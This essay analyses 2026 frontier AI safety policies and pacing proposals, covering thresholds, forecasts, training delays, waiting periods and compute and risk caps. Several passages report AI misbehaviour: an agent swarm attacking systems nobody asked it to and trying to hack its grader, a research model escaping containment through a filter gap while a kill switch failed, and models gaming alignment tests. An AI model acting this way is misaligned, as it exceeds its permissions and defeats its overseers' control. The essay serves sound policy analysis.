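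The old limit was never absolute, because Anthropic could change it with the approval of its own board. But the company had to change the text publicly before acting. Now the chief executive and one other officer usually decide whether the risk is acceptable, and the company publishes its reasons afterwards.

The value of this freedom depends on how good the company's estimates are. Suppose that L is 100 and a developer puts the risk of the third step at 0.5%. A strict limit would keep it at level 2, because it can't rule out crossing the threshold. If its estimate is right, the limit leaves it 0.485 units worse off. But developers have commercial reasons to believe low estimates, and if the true risk is 2%, the limit leaves it 1.06 units better off. The freedom to proceed is then better than the limit only if the low estimate is right more than 69% of the time. The critics need only believe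 that Anthropic's estimates are less reliable than this when it wants to go ahead, even if it is acting in good faith.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk. The company would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. These ceilings were fixed, and the framework called for tests whenever effective compute doubled.

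The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

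The same version contains a form of marginal-risk reasoning, which Anthropic adopted ten months later. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition concerns the increase in overall risk, which was 1.8 percentage points in the two-developer calculation. OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase would be meaningful either.

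OpenAI set out to rewrite its rules in 2026. Its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* introduces safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and requires reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and before release. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. The implied decision rule depends on what the reviewers accept. They are applying maximin if they reject every case that leaves a catastrophe possible, but are closer to expected value if they accept a small remaining risk for the sake of the benefits.

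Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, stayed closer to the idea of a buffer. It defines critical capability levels, which are policy thresholds, and "early warning evaluations" designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, with a buffer large enough to cover the gap between tests. It didn't say how large the buffer would be. Anthropic's sixfold buffer was 1.5 times the compute increase between its tests, and the same margin would require a ninefold buffer at Google DeepMind.

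In a later version, Google DeepMind says that it may test more often or lower the alert level if the rate of progress makes the buffer inadequate. This addresses the problem that faster progress shortens the time a buffer provides. It resembles robust decision making, with the pace of progress as the signpost and a stricter test schedule as the planned response. But the company says only that it "may" make these changes, and like the other two companies, it has made its safeguards depend partly on what others do.

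### Meeting a threshold by forecast

Whichever rule a company follows, it has to know roughly when it is approaching a threshold. In autumn 2026, Anthropic published unusually direct evidence about how hard that is.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a paragraph in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. On November 9, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment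 is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if two conditions hold. The company must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, and it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Unless the doubling has already been observed, the first condition requires a forecast, as an expected-value rule does. The second is closer to a "cannot rule out" rule, because automation only has to be a plausible cause.

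Allowing forecasts makes sense because a company measures progress on finished models, after the research that produced them is over. Suppose a developer gains one level a quarter, and its pace then doubles without anyone noticing for six months. It believes it has gained two levels in that time when it has gained four. A correct forecast removes this overshoot, so it partly replaces the old buffer. A forecast that confidently underestimated progress would hide the problem until testing revealed it.

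Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development, but that this has been difficult to define in measurable terms. In February 2026, it described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, it clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.4, released in July, excluded constant or slowing progress, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The determination appears to fall under that version. On November 12, Zinner found that the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was still the August risk report.

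Outside evaluators had come close to the same conclusion. Zinner reports METR's calculation that the figures in the unredacted August report imply an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times.

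These ranges are wide. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, a factor of 1.97 means 76-fold growth and a factor of 2 means 81-fold, a difference nobody can measure. But a factor of 1.3 means 17-fold growth, and a factor of 3 means 729-fold. A developer that set its test schedule for 17-fold growth would be badly unprepared for 729-fold growth.

The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The November determination rests on forecasts, and the withheld material includes forecasts for future models. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it wouldn't have settled the matter. But publication would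 have let outsiders judge how reliable the company's estimates are, which is what they most need to know under a policy that relies on those estimates.

METR's October review covered a different part of the August report, the claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

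The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as a developer's models become more capable. Under Anthropic's policy, the company can rely on this argument while the risk is merely plausible, but is later expected to provide more evidence about its models' behavior and monitoring. In practice, it has to produce that evidence before its models become too capable for the first argument to hold, and the faster it advances, the less time it has.

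Meanwhile, the tests are becoming less conclusive. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November 20 capability update, concludes that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Good results on the companies' own alignment tests may only show that models have learned to do well on those tests, and the risk is hard to bound with confidence even a few months ahead.

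Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the less the company could rule out, the more safeguards it had to add, so poor tests slowed it down. Under version 3, poor tests leave more room for judgment, and the company may go ahead if it judges the benefits large enough. I think this was the most important change in February 2026, more important than the loss of any particular threshold.

All of these policies tie safeguards to a level of capability without specifying how fast development should proceed, with the partial exception of the threshold for automated research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified this gap in its October roadmap, writing that rules against releasing dangerous models may need an added element on the pace of development. The company set a mid-January deadline for a policy framework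 on pace, and by the end of November it had delayed a training run and adopted a waiting period for new models.

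## Delays, waiting periods and risk caps proposed or adopted in 2026

The pacing measures of 2026 include delays and waiting periods that companies have adopted, and limits that outside researchers have proposed on the computing power used for capability research and on the risk a company may run each month. Most can be applied without knowing where the danger threshold is, but how much protection they give still depends on how near it is.

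### Amodei's case for slowing down

In his September essay, Amodei bases his case for slowing down on the recent acceleration of AI research and on an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident did minimal damage, but it led Amodei to warn about more capable swarms.

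Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Studying the alignment of that year's models, meaning whether they reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them how training goes wrong. He believes the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave developers even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, and they spent it on alignment. His argument supports waiting in order to learn, but only once there is something informative to study.

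His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators can verify promises about pace. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step on its own and has begun working with evaluators.

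### Six weeks before pretraining

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wants the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will postpone training further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment.

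A single delay postpones the next step but does not change the pace afterwards. If the threshold is nearer than Anthropic believes, the company will overshoot it by just as much once training resumes, unless its safeguards have improved in the meantime. Suppose safeguards raise the threshold by half a level a month while capability stands still. A six-week delay would then raise a threshold at 2.5 by about 0.7 levels, to 3.2, which makes a step to level 3 safe but not a step to level 4.

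A delay like this can easily be worthwhile in expected value. A developer at level 2 with L = 100 loses 103 units if it crosses the threshold on the next step, so giving up a tenth of a unit to delay is worthwhile if the delay lowers the probability of crossing by about 0.1 percentage points. Whether it does depends on how well Anthropic uses the time, and the company has to measure both alignment and security to know when to end the delay.

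Capability still advances during the delay because Anthropic's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project's model implies the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post of the announcement, asked whether Anthropic might use the computing power for later stages of training that it had planned anyway.

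Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic has probably given up much less than six weeks of its lead. Moving the staff could matter more than the delay. If the move made safeguards improve by 0.6 levels a month instead of 0.5, the threshold would be 1.2 levels higher after a year than without it.

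### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days from every frontier company and let a qualified agency extend it substantially.

Amodei aims to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies have long used AI for small parts of this work, such as writing code that filters data. Since there is no obvious point at which such help becomes dangerous, Amodei sets the limit in terms of time.

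If a model is past the danger threshold, the wait gives people a chance to discover this before the model can sabotage its successors. The wait therefore has to be longer than discovery takes. If discovery takes three months, a 14-day wait would be far too short and a 90-day wait barely enough. The wait doesn't protect against harm that the model causes outside capability research.

A wait slows progress most when progress is fastest. Suppose that work on each generation of models can't begin until the wait for the previous one is over. If a generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to the time. If a generation takes one month, it adds 47%. In practice people and older models keep working during the wait, so the delay is smaller. Lifland gives these median estimates, assuming that companies apply the wait throughout the period in which AI accelerates its own development:

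| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Even the longer wait gives much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Lifland considers it a good first step but wants it longer.

Robust decision making offers the best justification for a waiting period. The AI Futures Project has proposed a stricter version, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. It notes that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they expect it to have little effect. People with different forecasts can therefore agree on the rule without settling how fast AI will advance. The agency's power to change the length of the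 waiting period also resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive cap, although their cap limits the level a firm may reach rather than how long it must wait.

To enforce a waiting period, regulators have to decide which models are significantly more capable than earlier ones and which work counts as capability research. They also have to know what all of a company's chips are doing, because the company could secretly run the new model on unmonitored chips. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies should first report how they use their computing power and let independent auditors verify the reports.

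### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 18, cites as reasons for slowing down the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

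On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filter controlling which internet addresses the environment could look up, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

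During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In October it announced that it would cut off internet access during frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

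OpenAI's September pause resembles an adaptive plan in robust decision making, with an escape as the signpost and a halt as the response. It also follows Liski and Salanié's advice to pull back at once when doing so would prevent much of the damage. To know when to resume, OpenAI had to establish whether its containment worked. It can test that more directly than it can locate the danger threshold.

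But this kind of pause begins only after something has gone wrong. If the threshold is nearer than believed, the pause helps only if the first visible failure is small enough to survive. The failed kill switch also shows that a developer may not be able to retreat when it needs to. Stopping a model within 35 seconds shortens the delay after an alarm, but an escape that nobody notices can still last for months.

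### Limits on computing power

The AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation go further. The simplest is a temporary pause that requires companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. This would stop frontier training, but companies could still make existing models more efficient and stockpile data. If the threshold lies just ahead, a pause keeps companies from training past it, which is the maximin choice. It doesn't protect against models already in use.

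A less drastic option reserves perhaps 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the project would make companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. A company that used this share for capability research would pay for the computing power and give the results to its rivals. The project would start with a 5% share for safety, so that little would be lost even if companies misused all of it.

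Auditors can measure shares of computing power without estimating how dangerous a model is. But a fixed share stays the same even when there are signs that the threshold is near. Most of the added time also comes at fairly low capability levels, while the project thinks time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and stronger AI systems can help with safety research. It would therefore have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares accordingly.

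In a later proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping capability research at 15% of computing power. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of explosive self-improvement by a year. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect later.

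### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project's most ambitious option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's future operations, and the government would require it to stay below, for example, 1% a month. If the risk is the same every month and independent of what happened before, a company that stays exactly at the cap for n months has a probability of catastrophe of

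1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With three companies at the cap, the exponent is 3n:

| Period | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.4% | 30.4% |
| 24 months | 21.4% | 51.5% |

The project derived the figure from its estimate that regulation could lower the total risk from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, with three companies sharing that risk. If three companies each pose a 1% risk a month, the total risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. If regulation stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, as Gan assumes, the total would reach 60%, and the average risk per company would have to fall to about 0.57% a month to keep the total at 40%.

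The project itself calls the 1% cap enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread over the hours of a month, the cap allows about 14,000 times that risk per hour, and the outcome it covers is far worse than a plane crash.

A 1% monthly risk of catastrophe is never acceptable under maximin if a safe plan is available, but it can be justified under expected value if the harm would be less than about a hundred times that month's benefits. The project's reasoning is closer to minimizing the probability of catastrophe when a rival may also cause one. This is the same as maximizing expected value when the loss is so large that the other benefits hardly matter.

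According to the project, a cap on risk rewards slowing down only when this makes development safer. But a monthly cap can reward slowing down even when it doesn't. Suppose each step carries a 3% risk however quickly the developer takes it. Taking one step a month would break the cap, while taking one a quarter would comply, at about 1% a month. Nine steps carry a total risk of 24% at either pace. A limit on total risk would not have this flaw, but assessors would have to estimate risks much further into the future.

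If the threshold is nearer than the assessors believe, a company can comply with the cap and still be in great danger. The project would take a weighted average of the assessors' estimates. Two equally weighted estimates of monthly risk, 0.5% and 1.5%, would average exactly 1%, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would use only the higher figure, and the company would have to slow down. Existing assessments can't yet be used this way. According to the project, METR's report on frontier risk, for example, contains no numerical estimates.

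By late November, members of the project had come to oppose relying on such assessments for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and that assessors under commercial pressure might approve dangerous models anyway. He compares the approach to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge, which is risky even for a driver who knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected.

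### Driving in fog

Häggström, one of Bostrom's critics, uses a similar image to argue that slowing down isn't enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver can barely see, and says the driver needs to stop the car. He first compared Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 km/h after the November essay.

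Häggström's image of driving in fog matches the basic result for a fixed threshold and no learning, where a slower developer crosses the same threshold later. Speed matters if the driver can see some distance ahead. With a one-second reaction time and ordinary braking, a car needs about 70 meters to stop from 90 km/h, 63 meters from 85 and 28 meters from 50, so a driver who can see 40 meters ahead is safe at 50 km/h but not at 85. Häggström assumes the driver can't see ahead, while Amodei expects to see further as research progresses. The incidents of 2026 suggest that at least some problems become visible before a catastrophe, but they can't show that the decisive one will.

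Häggström also calculates that the 14-day waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days if six more generations of models lead to the point of no return and nothing advances during the waits. Lifland's estimate of four weeks is for a different milestone, but it suggests that even 84 days may be generous.

### Why Amodei won't stop

Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes it can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he says, it would stop. He also thinks a leading company can get the rest of the industry to adopt better practices. For example, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, other companies have a reason to copy it.

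In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that a pause would be a blunder if development later resumed from a worse position. He compares pacing to flattening a curve, with developers speeding up when security and society are ready and slowing down when they aren't. But he warns that nobody has settled what this means in practice.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. So the dispute is partly about whether to slow down before seeking an agreement or to pause first and resume only if negotiations fail.

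### Which disagreements are about facts

Amodei and Lifland disagree most clearly about how much a month of safety work reduces the risk. Amodei thinks a year or two of good work could greatly reduce it and that the right choices can make it "very small". Lifland thinks making it very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that this will remain true of much stronger ones.

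Anthropic's delay could provide some evidence on this if the embedded evaluators tested its alignment and security before and after the delay. The effect depends on resources as well as time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that diverting compute from customers to safety research could reduce a 75% risk to 51% without delaying capabilities.

Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China learns so much from American models. They disagree more about what China would do in that year than about how close it is.

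A commenter on StanislavKrym's post shows how much the case for stopping depends on rivals' reactions. In the commenter's example, the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic keeps going and 60% if it stops and others race ahead. Stopping is then the worse choice if the others are certain to continue. If stopping might persuade them all to stop too, and this would avert the catastrophe, it is the better choice when the chance of persuading them is above 50%. That cutoff falls to 20% if the chance of a good outcome when others race ahead is 75% instead of 60%. The calculation leaves out the benefits lost by stopping and assumes that Anthropic's choice determines who wins the race.

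### Which disagreements are about the decision rule

Häggström's objection is moral, so better estimates wouldn't settle it. He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world must unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. Amodei supports a longer legal waiting period but won't adopt it alone, and Häggström rejects that condition. His principle concerns what a company may do itself, whereas the commenter's calculation concerns only what happens to the world. The principle also differs from maximin, since stopping alone may leave the worst case unchanged if rivals continue.

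Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to do while the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Lifland's main goal is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. A developer that can't establish whether it can build AI safely would keep going under Amodei's standard, though more slowly, while under Lifland's it would stay where it is unless a rival forced it to move. In the example, a developer at level 2 that can neither rule out nor prove a threshold at 2.5 is in this position.
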